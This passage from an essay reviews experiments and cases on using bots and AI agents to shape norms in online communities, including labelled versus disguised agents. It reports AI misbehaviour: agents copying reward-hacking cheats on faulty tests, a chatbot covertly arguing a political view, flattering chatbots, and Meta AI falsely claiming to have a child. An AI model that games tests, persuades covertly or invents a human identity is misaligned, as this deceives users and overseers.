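In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random, and both partners typed a name for the same photograph of a face. Each partner earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

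Confederates planted in each group then all began typing the same new name and continued until the end. In five of the groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and by the last round an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other players switched in every group. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

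The paper calls the confederates a "committed minority". According to the *Supplementary Materials* (2018), they typed the same preset name whatever anyone else did, and participants couldn't tell them from ordinary players. A short program could do the same, so the result applies fairly directly to covert bots in this kind of game.

A quarter is enough even though switching loses money at first. While three in four partners still use the old name, a player who sticks with it gains an average of 5 cents a round, and a player who switches loses 5 cents. Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people type whichever name they have seen most often in their last dozen or so rounds. By chance, some people meet confederates repeatedly. If 25% of partners use the new name, the chance that at least 7 of someone's last 12 partners used it is about 1.4%. If only 15% use it, the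 chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

If the camera forum has 40 human posters, adding 14 artificial members would make just over a quarter of the group artificial. But that figure isn't a reliable guide for moderators. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal tipping point, and in their simulations, fewer than 10% can be enough if people value the new convention twice as much as the old one. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that tipping points depend on the structure of the group and on how people think.

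The bigger problem is that a name for a face is a convention, like the words for shapes in Chen and colleagues' experiment, whereas being patient with beginners takes time no matter how many other people do it. Centola and colleagues suggest their results might apply to standards of civility on Facebook, but whether they do depends on how much effort civility takes.

### A generous player nobody could pick out

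Mutzner and colleagues tested an example that costs money to follow. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one program. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four players.

A token in the pot therefore becomes 1.5 tokens, of which each player gets 0.375. The giver loses 0.625 on every token given, while the group as a whole gains 0.5. If all four players give everything, each ends the round with 150 tokens. If three give everything and the fourth keeps everything, the three end with 112.5 each and the fourth with 212.5. The stakes were small, since 1,500 tokens were worth £1 and giving all 100 cost a player about 4 pence.

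In some groups the program gave all its tokens every round, in others it gave nothing, and in the rest it matched the group's average from the round before. Participants didn't know which of these rules it followed.

People gave 40 to 50 tokens at first and gradually dropped to 30 or 40, whichever program was in their group. Compared with people grouped with the program that gave everything, those grouped with the program that gave nothing contributed 1.1 tokens more in the main statistical model, and those grouped with the matching program contributed 2.8 fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from 4.5 tokens fewer to 6.7 more, which is consistent with a small benefit from the generous program but not a large one.

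That model may understate the program's influence, because it holds constant what the other players gave in the previous round. If that figure includes the program's own tokens, the model removes the main way a generous program could affect anyone. The plain averages avoid this problem, but they also largely overlapped, and groups with the generous program tended to be only slightly ahead.

Mutzner and colleagues think the way they reported results to players probably mattered. After each round, people saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not who had given what. Suppose the three people gave 40 tokens each and the program gave 100, for a total of 220. Each person could work out that the other three players had given 180 between them, but not whether one had been very generous or all three had given 60. Nobody could single out the generous player and admire it, or feel embarrassed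 by the comparison. The program was also only one player in four, so the other people's choices diluted its example.

But hidden contributions can't be the whole explanation. If the program had given nothing, the total in that example would have been 120 instead of 220, a difference anyone could see. If people had matched what others seemed to be giving, they would have given noticeably more in the generous program's groups. Participants responded only weakly to what others had given in the previous round, and their own previous contribution better predicted what they gave next.

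They also had a good financial reason to ignore the example. If three people give nothing and the program gives everything, each person finishes the round with 137.5 tokens, 37.5 more than if the program had also given nothing. A patient agent can create the same temptation on a forum, where members might leave repeated questions about shutters for it to answer.

### Where artificial members did change behavior

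Feng and colleagues' donation experiment looks much more encouraging. People pledged more to a children's charity after chatting about it with five openly artificial agents. They chose an amount between $0 and $5, knowing that it would come out of their $5 fee, so the pledge was more than a stated intention. Of the 13 people whose agents resembled them, 8 raised their pledge, compared with 4 of the 16 whose agents did not. The first group also felt more pressure to give and had a stronger sense that giving was normal and approved of.

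However, Feng and colleagues had no comparison group without agents. Some people might have given more after half an hour simply because they had spent it thinking about needy children. The agents, which combined scripts with replies from GPT-4, also argued for giving. At least some of the questions about pressure concerned the agents themselves, so participants may have learned what the five agents appeared to approve of without changing their minds about what people approve of. One participant nevertheless wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

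In another experiment, playing with honest bots made people less honest. *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (2026) describes a game in which groups of five searched a grid of 225 hidden numbers for the highest. In each round, every player opened three cells and rated each with up to five stars. Cells with a larger share of the stars turned darker on everyone's screen, so honest ratings helped the other players. Players scored points for the numbers they opened, and the researchers paid them by rank, with €20 for first place, €15 for second and €10 for the rest. Of the 185 participants, 115 each unknowingly played with four bots.

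When the bots rated honestly, people found higher numbers but also cheated more often, giving good cells few stars and bad cells many. This makes sense in a contest, because a player surrounded by honest raters can use their information while misleading them. People rated most honestly alongside bots designed to maximize the group's score, and the researchers believe participants followed a pattern those bots had set. But only 20 people played with these bots, which also visited different cells and rated a different number of them than the ordinary honest bots did. The game measured real behavior, but its prizes make it more like an online marketplace than a hobby forum.

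Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis also found that bots can help groups without setting an example. In their 2017 experiment, people in a network each had to choose a color that differed from their neighbors' colors, so copying a neighboring bot would have been a mistake. Bots that occasionally chose at random helped groups escape arrangements in which they had got stuck. *Using Bots to Enhance Human Cooperation*, from Christakis's Human Nature Lab, describes such bots as "dumb AI" that helps people to help themselves. In the lab's later work, bots introduce people to one another, changing who deals with whom.

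Cooperation can therefore rise after bots arrive without anyone copying them. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, show this in a mathematical model. People in the basic version copy successful neighbors but never copy bots. Suppose that helping a neighbor costs *c* and gives the neighbor *b*, and that everyone has *k* neighbors. If the bots reward helpers and give nothing to freeloaders, helping becomes more common than freeloading in the long run when the share of bots exceeds

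((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

If each member has four neighbors and the cost of helping is two sevenths of the benefit, the share of bots has to exceed 1 in 21. Bots that do nothing can also help, because they separate helpers from freeloaders, but their share has to exceed 1 in 6. In simulations with the same values, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. Above that share, they kept helpers apart from each other. These results are theoretical and are not evidence about people, but they give moderators a reason not to assume that a forum became kinder because its members learned from the bots.

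A robot that admitted its mistakes comes closer to setting an example. In an experiment that Margaret Traeger and colleagues published in 2020, groups of three people played a cooperative game with a robot. When the robot admitted errors and made other vulnerable remarks, the people talked more with one another than in groups whose robot made neutral remarks or kept quiet. Everyone knew the remarks came from the robot. But talking more is not the same as admitting mistakes, so the robot may have relaxed people rather than given them something to copy.

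### What makes an example worth copying

Forum posts carry a name, unlike contributions in Mutzner and colleagues' game, so members can see that the same account has been patient many times. This should help Forum Helper. Votes are usually anonymous, so an agent that only votes up kind posts is much like the generous program in the game, because members see a total and can't tell who contributed to it.

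An example's effect may also depend on whether the people who see it can see one another. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2010) describes a networked version of the contribution game with planted players who either cooperated or didn't. Two people connected to the same planted player gave more similar amounts when they were also connected to each other. An example should therefore work better in a public thread, where everyone can see how others respond, than in a private message.

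But in a contribution game described in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (2009), contributions tended to fall over time even though players saw exactly what each member of their group had given. Contributions tended to rise in a version where players could pay one unit to take three away from someone else. Patient replies may likewise need the support of some disapproval of impatient ones, which might have to come from human members.

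The number of examples probably matters too. In a "complex contagion", people take up a behavior only after several different contacts have shown it to them, and *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) says that many social processes work this way. Feng and colleagues' participants faced five agents who all agreed, whereas Mutzner and colleagues' participants had one program among three people. That could explain some of the difference between the two results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much.

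An example that takes no sacrifice to set, like a program's patience, may also be less convincing. The generous program had no use for its tokens, and Feng and colleagues' agents had no money to donate. None of these experiments compared an example that required a sacrifice with one that didn't, so it is still a guess that people would discount the second kind. Moderators who wanted the example to involve a real sacrifice could have Forum Helper report something they had done themselves, such as mailing a spare shutter spring to a beginner. The moderators would then be setting the example, and the agent would only publicize it.

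The results best fit the explanation that people follow an example when they lose little by doing so. People copied in Centola and colleagues' game, where they gained by it. They mostly didn't in Mutzner and colleagues' game, where copying lost them money, or in the rating game, where it could lower their rank. Feng and colleagues' participants gave up some of their fee, but on average only about a dollar, even when the agents resembled them. This suggests that members of the camera forum would copy Forum Helper's thank-you notes, which take five seconds, much more readily than its patience with repeated questions about shutters.

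### After the agent leaves

None of these experiments removed the artificial members and then observed the same group, so they don't show whether a norm lasts after the agent stops posting. If it doesn't, the agent is providing a continuing service rather than establishing a norm.

Centola and colleagues' confederates stayed until the end, but the new name would probably have stayed in use if they had left. Suppose 6 of a group's 24 players are confederates and 72% of the other 18 have switched. Without the confederates, 13 of the 18 people still use the new name, so players still gain by matching them. A habit that takes effort lacks this incentive to keep it going.

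Mutzner and colleagues tested whether the program's influence carried over to another game. After the ten rounds, each participant made a single choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which both do well if they cooperate but each does better by betraying the other. Slightly more than half cooperated, with no systematic difference between those who had played with a generous program and those who had played with a selfish one. People who had given more to the pot were more likely to cooperate, so their habits seemed to carry over. But the program had barely changed those habits, which left little for the test to detect.

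Feng and colleagues' whole study took about 28 minutes, which they list as a key limitation because norms usually take longer to develop. A pledge made right after five agents have urged someone to give is weak evidence of what that person will do next month.

### Agents pick up habits too

A language-model agent reads the forum it posts in and may start to copy what it reads, although moderators usually assume it will keep setting the example they chose.

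In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

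A sarcastic reply with forty upvotes might affect Forum Helper similarly to an accepted cheat, though Vaid tested only programming. In the experiments, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Moderators could therefore restart the agent regularly and repeat its instructions, as well as choosing the model carefully.

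Some models may need less social encouragement than people do to adopt something new. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same hypothetical choices that people had faced in earlier surveys. The models generally chose a policy or messaging app after fewer friends had adopted it. In simulated networks where GPT agents replaced 20% of the people, a new app reached 2.22 times as many members on average. These models are old and the spread was only simulated, but similar agents could amplify a forum's bad habits as easily as its good ones.

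Agents can also abandon a norm without a bad example to follow. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that groups of agents running Llama-3.1-70B abandoned an established convention when the model had a strong bias toward another, even though no committed minority was promoting the alternative. If moderators run twenty agents on the same model, all twenty could shift the same way, which would look to members like a new consensus.

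## Whether the influence survives a label

Moderators who want to disguise Forum Helper as a person can point to an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. In it, 698 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each with one partner for at least 50 rounds. About half played with a human and the rest with a bot that ran a learning algorithm, not a language model. The researchers told some players the truth about their partner and misled the others, so 160 people played with a bot they thought was human and 180 played with a human they thought was a bot. This design separates the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of what people think the partner is.

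The bots rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of betrayal. People who played with them cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 41% for people who played with humans. But when players knew that a bot was a bot, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, which more than offset the bots' five-point advantage. People also cooperated less with a human partner if they believed that partner was a bot.

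In the first round, this belief made no significant difference. By the second round it did, whether or not the partner had just cooperated, and 50 rounds of experience didn't close the gap. The researchers told another 190 players that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human partner, but this didn't help. The algorithm may have caused part of the later gap, because it lowered its target whenever people cooperated less, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

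### The machine penalty in groups

Researchers now call this gap the machine penalty, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Nearly 2,000 people, in groups of four, played 20 rounds of a contribution game much like Mutzner and colleagues'. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Those people contributed an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens a round.

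The gap persisted when players could see what each of the others had given, and when they could pay either to reward or to punish one another. It disappeared only when they could both reward and punish. Compared with having just one of these options, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought they were playing with machines. Among people who knew their partners were human, contributions fell by about one token, though this may be due to chance. So the gap may have closed partly because people became a little less generous to humans.

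The result most relevant to a forum is exploratory. Players who were told that only one or two of their partners were machines gave as much as players who believed their groups were all human. The camera forum, with 40 human posters and one labeled agent, is much more like the groups with one or two machines. Mutzner and colleagues, who also put one program among three people, found that calling it an AI made no measurable difference to what people gave. If members do discount a labeled example, moderators might try to compensate by adding more labeled agents, but each addition would make the forum more like the groups in which the penalty appeared.

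Makovi and colleagues also noticed that when only rewards were available, players who thought their partners were human kept their contributions steady after two or three rewards, while those who thought their partners were machines tended to cut theirs, as if testing whether they could earn the same reward for less. A member whom Forum Helper thanks for every post might similarly learn that a careless answer earns the same thanks as a good one.

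Language-model agents can avoid the penalty by acting fairly, but apparently not by being as generous as possible. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players exchanged messages with a new partner before each round. In the main comparison, players knew whether they were facing humans or machines. GPT-4 agents told to be cooperative almost always were, but people cooperated with them significantly less than with humans. Agents told to be fair, while putting their own interests slightly first, sometimes broke their promises, yet people cooperated with them about as much as with humans.

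The researchers also paid players a bonus for correctly guessing how often other participants had cooperated. Guesses were highest among people who had played with the fair agents, higher even than among those who had played with humans. These guesses measure a descriptive norm, which formed despite the label. However, the players were guessing how other people treat an agent, not how they treat one another.

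Forum Helper's endless patience makes it more like the cooperative agent than the fair one, so members might take advantage of it with or without a label. One remedy would be to have it ask for something in return. For example, it could ask a beginner it has helped to answer the next beginner's question.

The wording of a label may also matter. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants reciprocated much more with a machine when they knew a human would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. A label reading "automated, run by the moderators to support our volunteers" might therefore work better than "automated" alone, though the experiment did not involve posting on a forum.

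### Awards from people and bots on Reddit

These games involved money and strangers. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to Forum Helper's thank-you notes, and they did it on Reddit itself. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 large subreddits, including r/personalfinance and r/explainlikeimfive.

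A control group received nothing. Everyone else received an award worth one dollar, which appeared as a badge below their contribution, and a short private message. The sender appeared to be either an ordinary user ("Hi, Reddit stranger") or a bot ("I'm a bot, beep boop"). The message praised the recipient's reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. With two types of sender, four reasons and the control group, there were nine groups of 263 to 275 contributions each. The same automated procedure ran all the sending accounts, including those that appeared human.

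None of the eight kinds of award increased how much recipients wrote over the next 12 hours, relative to the control group. Lottery awards from a bot seemed to reduce how often recipients posted (p = 0.027), how many words they wrote (p = 0.009) and how positive their tone was (p = 0.037). People praised for their morals by an apparent human later received more votes on their contributions (p = 0.048).

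Recipients were also more likely to reply to an apparent human than to a bot, usually with thanks or a friendly remark. They replied less often to a human who mentioned a lottery than to one who praised their reasoning or morals. This suggests they noticed who had sent the award and why.

The results for activity are weak evidence, as Oda and colleagues largely acknowledge. They had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected p-values. If none of the eight awards had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant on a given outcome is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by eight, which raises even the 0.009 to 0.072. The increase in votes after moral praise isn't significant after correction either.

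They also accept that nine groups may have been too many for their sample, since people's activity on Reddit varies a lot from day to day. An earlier experiment on Reddit did find that awards encouraged people, but it had only two groups and about three times as many observations, and it used anonymous awards. It also took place before Reddit suspended its old award system in mid-2023 and later replaced it with a more commercial one. Halfway through Oda and colleagues' data collection, Reddit changed how it notified people about awards.

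Awards from apparent humans had no clear effect on activity, so the experiment can't show whether a label weakens that effect. The label did reduce conversation, which could be a real loss on the camera forum, where a thank-you note might lead two members to start talking.

The experiment didn't test the effect of public example either, because only the recipient could see who had sent the award. The researchers considered adding public comments written by GPT-4 but found them too generic and repetitive to pass as human. The Zurich accounts did pass as human on r/changemyview, so better models or more elaborate prompting can evidently solve that problem.

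Oda and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, but they admit to acting "without the participants' informed consent and with a mild form of deception." The praise was part of the deception because they assigned the reasons for it at random, so someone could have been congratulated on their moral integrity for posting a tip about cheap flights. They decided against collecting more data, since the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone. They plan to explain the experiment in a public Reddit post, which many recipients will presumably never see.

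### Hiding the purpose instead of the program

An operator can also disclose that an agent is automated but hide its purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who all knew they were using a chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. The other users kept the ordinary chatbot during those eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

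Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

The covert chatbot argued for basic income less often and more briefly than the open one, so the tenfold difference in their effects doesn't measure the effect of honesty alone. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it come up. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for the users who never received the argument raises the covert effect only to 0.068, so rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. A passing remark is probably also less convincing than a sustained case.

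The experiment does show how much an operator gives up to hide a purpose, because the chatbot had to be brief and wait for a suitable moment. Even so, its users found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Marta would have more freedom, since few people would suspect a hobbyist who thanks people in every thread.

Changing opinions in private chats is also different from changing a group's norms. Velez and colleagues asked users what they thought of a basic income, not what they believed others thought. The users were alone with the chatbot, so they could not watch how a group behaved or fear its disapproval.

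A label may also make an agent's example much less informative while leaving its arguments as persuasive as ever. A good argument for a basic income is still good if a program wrote it, but a thank-you note on the camera forum must come from a member to be evidence of how members behave.

### Labels on messages

Research on labeled messages mostly concerns arguments, and the early results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, but other researchers found little or no penalty.

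Some larger experiments have since found that a label makes almost no difference to opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some nothing about who wrote it. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The effect was an estimated 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. It was practically the same with the AI label as with no label.

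In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) put an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy. The label made their 3,861 respondents consider the article less accurate and take less interest in the policy, but it did not change their support for the policy.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Attitudes moved by only 6.3 points in a third group that also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which position it would argue for.

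This is awkward for supporters of community consent, who want moderators to explain what an agent is for. A notice that Forum Helper is there to encourage thank-you notes might halve its effect. But the instructions that people saw also included an order to hide the persuasive goal, which would make almost anyone suspicious. The moderators' notice would contain no such order, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test the parts of the instructions separately. A smaller effect isn't necessarily a failure if it comes from members deciding for themselves how much the example should count.

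A warning can also change what people think of an agent without reducing its influence much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI label had no measurable effect. Explicit warnings about flattery made people see the chatbot as less objective but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

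Labels seem to matter more when the message is meant to make someone feel appreciated. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reviews research in which people rated the same AI-written reply as less empathetic if they thought an AI wrote it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, unless people believed an AI had written them. When both kinds of reply were correctly labeled, people felt equally heard. So a label may only reduce the effect of Forum Helper's thanks to that of an ordinary member's.

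Moderators who disclose the agent may lose trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. Honest labels may also help unlabeled agents like Marta. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites research suggesting that labeling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

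### Testing a label in a live community

Labeling Forum Helper as an AI probably reduces its influence most when it thanks someone personally or relies on them to return a favor. The label probably has little effect when the agent posts a correct way to free a sticky shutter, or when people see its contribution only as part of a group total.

A labeled agent's influence may also depend heavily on how sure people are of themselves. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but that robots' influence as a source of information grows when the right answer is uncertain. A newcomer who doesn't know whether to attach a photograph may therefore follow a labeled agent's example, while someone with ten years on the forum may ignore it.

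A labeled agent could still be a credible guide to what the forum approves of, because it posts on the moderators' behalf. Readers of Civilbot's labeled replies took them as a sign that the community rejected hate speech. So a label should weaken the agent's influence on descriptive norms (what members think others do) more than on injunctive norms (what they think others approve of). This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared how labeled and unlabeled agents changed what members of a working community did and believed.

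Researchers could make the comparison without fake personas by randomly assigning communities to four groups. In the first, human volunteers would write patient replies to beginners and post them under their own names. In the second, a labeled agent would post similar replies written by volunteers, after the same delay. The third would get the labeled agent and a notice explaining its purpose, and the fourth would get neither agent nor volunteers. As in the test suggested earlier for bots that object to abuse, the researchers would study the behavior and beliefs of members who never received a reply, during the trial and afterwards.

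The difference between the first two sets would show how much the label reduces the agents' influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two sets, the researchers would need about 63 communities in each set, or 252 across all four. When Foote and colleagues asked 58 subreddits to take part in their chatbot study, seven agreed. At that rate, the researchers would have to approach about 2,100 communities. Showing that a label hardly reduces the influence would take even more, because they would have to rule out small differences too.

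Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that on open platforms such as Bluesky, independent researchers can build their own feeds, apps and moderation tools instead of waiting for a company to cooperate. That would make the trial easier to run, but the researchers would still need the communities to agree.

This trial would compare Forum Helper with real volunteers, not with Marta. Testing Marta would require some deception, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues observe that a machine can't ask someone's permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. They suggest that people could agree to a general policy in advance, as orchestras did when they adopted auditions behind a screen to hide who was playing. But a jury can see the screen and knows that a musician is behind it, while forum members would know only that some of the accounts thanking them might be machines. To keep the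 comparison fair, every community in the trial would need the same warning, which could make members suspicious of one another even where all the accounts were human.

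## What happened when platforms supplied their own activity

Platforms have been adding invented members and automated commenters to their own sites for at least 20 years. They usually wanted to increase activity rather than improve behavior, and few compared the results with any baseline. But these were working communities that lasted for months or years, unlike the groups in most of the experiments.

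### Reddit's first month

The cold-start problem is circular, since people visit a site because others post there, and post because others visit. Suppose visitors to a new link-sharing site come back only if they find ten new links a day, and each regular submits one link every two days. The site then needs 20 regulars. With only five, it gets two or three links a day, so visitors stop returning and eventually the regulars leave too. If the founders post the missing seven or eight links a day themselves, some visitors become regulars, and the founders can stop once there are 20.

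In 2005, Reddit's founders, Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian, submitted links by hand under silly, made-up usernames. Ohanian told Big Think that many of the early users "were actually Steve and me with aliases." They worried that newcomers would be disheartened to see that one account had submitted every link, so they used the aliases to suggest a variety of people. Ohanian called it deception but didn't feel too bad about it, because Reddit had no comments yet and so he never used the aliases to praise his own posts.

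The aliases also seeded a norm. Huffman said in a video for the online educator Udacity that he and Ohanian submitted the kind of articles they wanted people to read, and that this "set the tone" for the site (described in The Daily Dot's *How Reddit's cofounders built Reddit with an army of fake accounts*).

Ohanian says that about a month in, the founders spent a whole day reading and voting without submitting anything, and realized that the site was active without them. Huffman remembers fake users lasting for the first couple of months. Derek Mead, who wrote about the same video for Motherboard, adds that the founders' standards held as real users arrived and the fake accounts faded away. The evidence is a founder's memory of his own success, but if it's right, Reddit is the best example of a seeded norm outlasting the accounts that seeded it, which none of the experiments tested.

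Reddit's growth doesn't show that inventing users works, either. Suppose 1,000 new sites launch, 900 of them with invented users, and 1% succeed whether they invent users or not. Ten sites succeed, and nine of those started with invented users. Another 891 sites invented users and failed, but few people interview their founders. Anyone who interviews only the successful founders will hear that nine out of ten invented users, although it made no difference.

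Reddit also had an unusual advantage. It was the first company to launch from the first round of Y Combinator, a program that funds startups. Paul Graham, whose essays had a large following among programmers, kept recommending it, and Ohanian calls Graham's readers invaluable. Those readers may explain the site's tone as well as its growth, because they had much the same interests as the founders and might have posted similar links without any example to follow. Huffman said that social websites need "a little bit of magic," and he wasn't sure that he and Ohanian could have repeated their success.

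The visitors were wrong only about how many other people were there. They didn't lose much, because an article is worth the same whoever submits it, and they could judge it for themselves.

### Ashley Madison's invented women

People pay dating sites to meet other people. Ashley Madison, which launched in 2002 for people in relationships who wanted affairs, promised new members thousands of women in their city. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), some members encountered "engager profiles", fake members that the company used until August 2014 to send winks, automated replies and stock messages. In 2014 there were 28,417 of these profiles, all but three of them female. Staff built them from the details and photographs of real members who had been inactive for at least a year.

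The company aimed these messages at members who had no credits in their accounts. The FTC alleged that until April 2013, many such members bought full membership to write to or chat with the fake profiles. These members had no way to tell the fake profiles from real ones.

Reddit's founders could stop using invented users after a month or two, but Ashley Madison was still running fake members 12 years after its launch. Americans had created 15.8 million male profiles on the site and 3.2 million female ones, or about five men for every woman. On Reddit, invented users attracted readers, who then submitted links themselves and made the invented users unnecessary. Invented women mostly attract men, which doesn't fix a shortage of women. Ashley Madison therefore had no natural point at which to stop, and the fake members, which might have begun as a way to get the site going, became a substitute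 for the women it lacked.

The FTC treated the profiles as deception because the company had led members to believe that real women were interested in them. Even covert seeding that moderators consider a harmless white lie would become fraud with only small changes. Marta, the invented retired teacher, would be an engager profile if the camera forum charged for private messages and she wrote "I'd love to hear more about your rangefinder" to members who hadn't paid.

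The FTC (2016) announced that the operators would pay $1.6 million to settle charges by the agency, 13 states and the District of Columbia. The judgment was for $8.75 million, but the FTC suspended part of it. The payment was less than two weeks of the site's estimated US revenue for 2015. The amount is a poor guide to how seriously regulators took the fake women, because most of the case concerned a data breach that exposed 36 million users, and only one of the five counts concerned the profiles. The company settled, so the allegations never went to trial.

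According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), another company, JDI Dating, paid $616,165 in an October 2014 settlement over practices similar to Ashley Madison's. Reuters also reported that Ashley Madison shut down its American fakes in 2014, but some US users were still exchanging messages with foreign ones until late 2015.

### Meta's characters and a child who didn't exist

In September 2023, Meta added 28 AI characters to Facebook and Instagram, with names, pictures and life stories. Liv's profile described a "proud Black queer momma of two", and Grandpa Brian was supposedly a retired businessman. According to Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*, the profiles were labelled "AI managed by Meta", so users could find out they were AI.

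404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reports that users almost universally ignored Meta's AI characters, which stopped posting in April 2024. The characters became famous only around the new year, after a Meta vice president, Connor Hayes, told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AIs to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do." People went looking for these AIs, found the old characters, and assumed the plan had begun.

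Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) describes widespread outrage, including complaints about "digital blackface", and reports that users couldn't block, restrict or report the AI profiles. Meta blamed a bug for the blocking problem and deleted the accounts on January 3, 2025. Axios counts 28 removals, but Slashdot's summary of 404 Media's article says 15 of the accounts were already gone.

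Part of the outrage came from an exchange between Liv and Karen Attiah, a columnist for *The Washington Post*. The chatbot's replies described its creators as predominantly white, with no Black people among them, and Fortune (2025) quotes a reply that gave a headcount. These replies are weak evidence about Meta's staff, because a language model generally lacks reliable information about who built it and can easily generate a false answer that suits the question. They did show that nobody with Liv's supposed life was behind the account. Labeling the account "AI" doesn't address the objection that the operator borrowed the identity of a group it may not have consulted.

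The characters also suggest that a label isn't enough. Supporters of community consent want people to be able to refuse an agent, but a bug kept these users from blocking the characters. Still, the characters had failed long before the protests, when most people didn't know they existed, so the label and the bug probably explain little of that failure. The simplest explanation is that people had no reason to follow fictional characters.

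Meta had more trouble when it put a chatbot into groups that people did care about. In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City parents asked about others' experiences with school programs for children who are both gifted and disabled. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* reports that the top-ranked comment came from Meta AI, the company's chatbot, which claimed to have such a child and recommended a particular public school. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the chatbot apologized when members confronted it, saying it was "just a large language model" without experiences or children. In a forum near Boston for swapping unwanted things, it offered a camera and an air conditioner that didn't exist.

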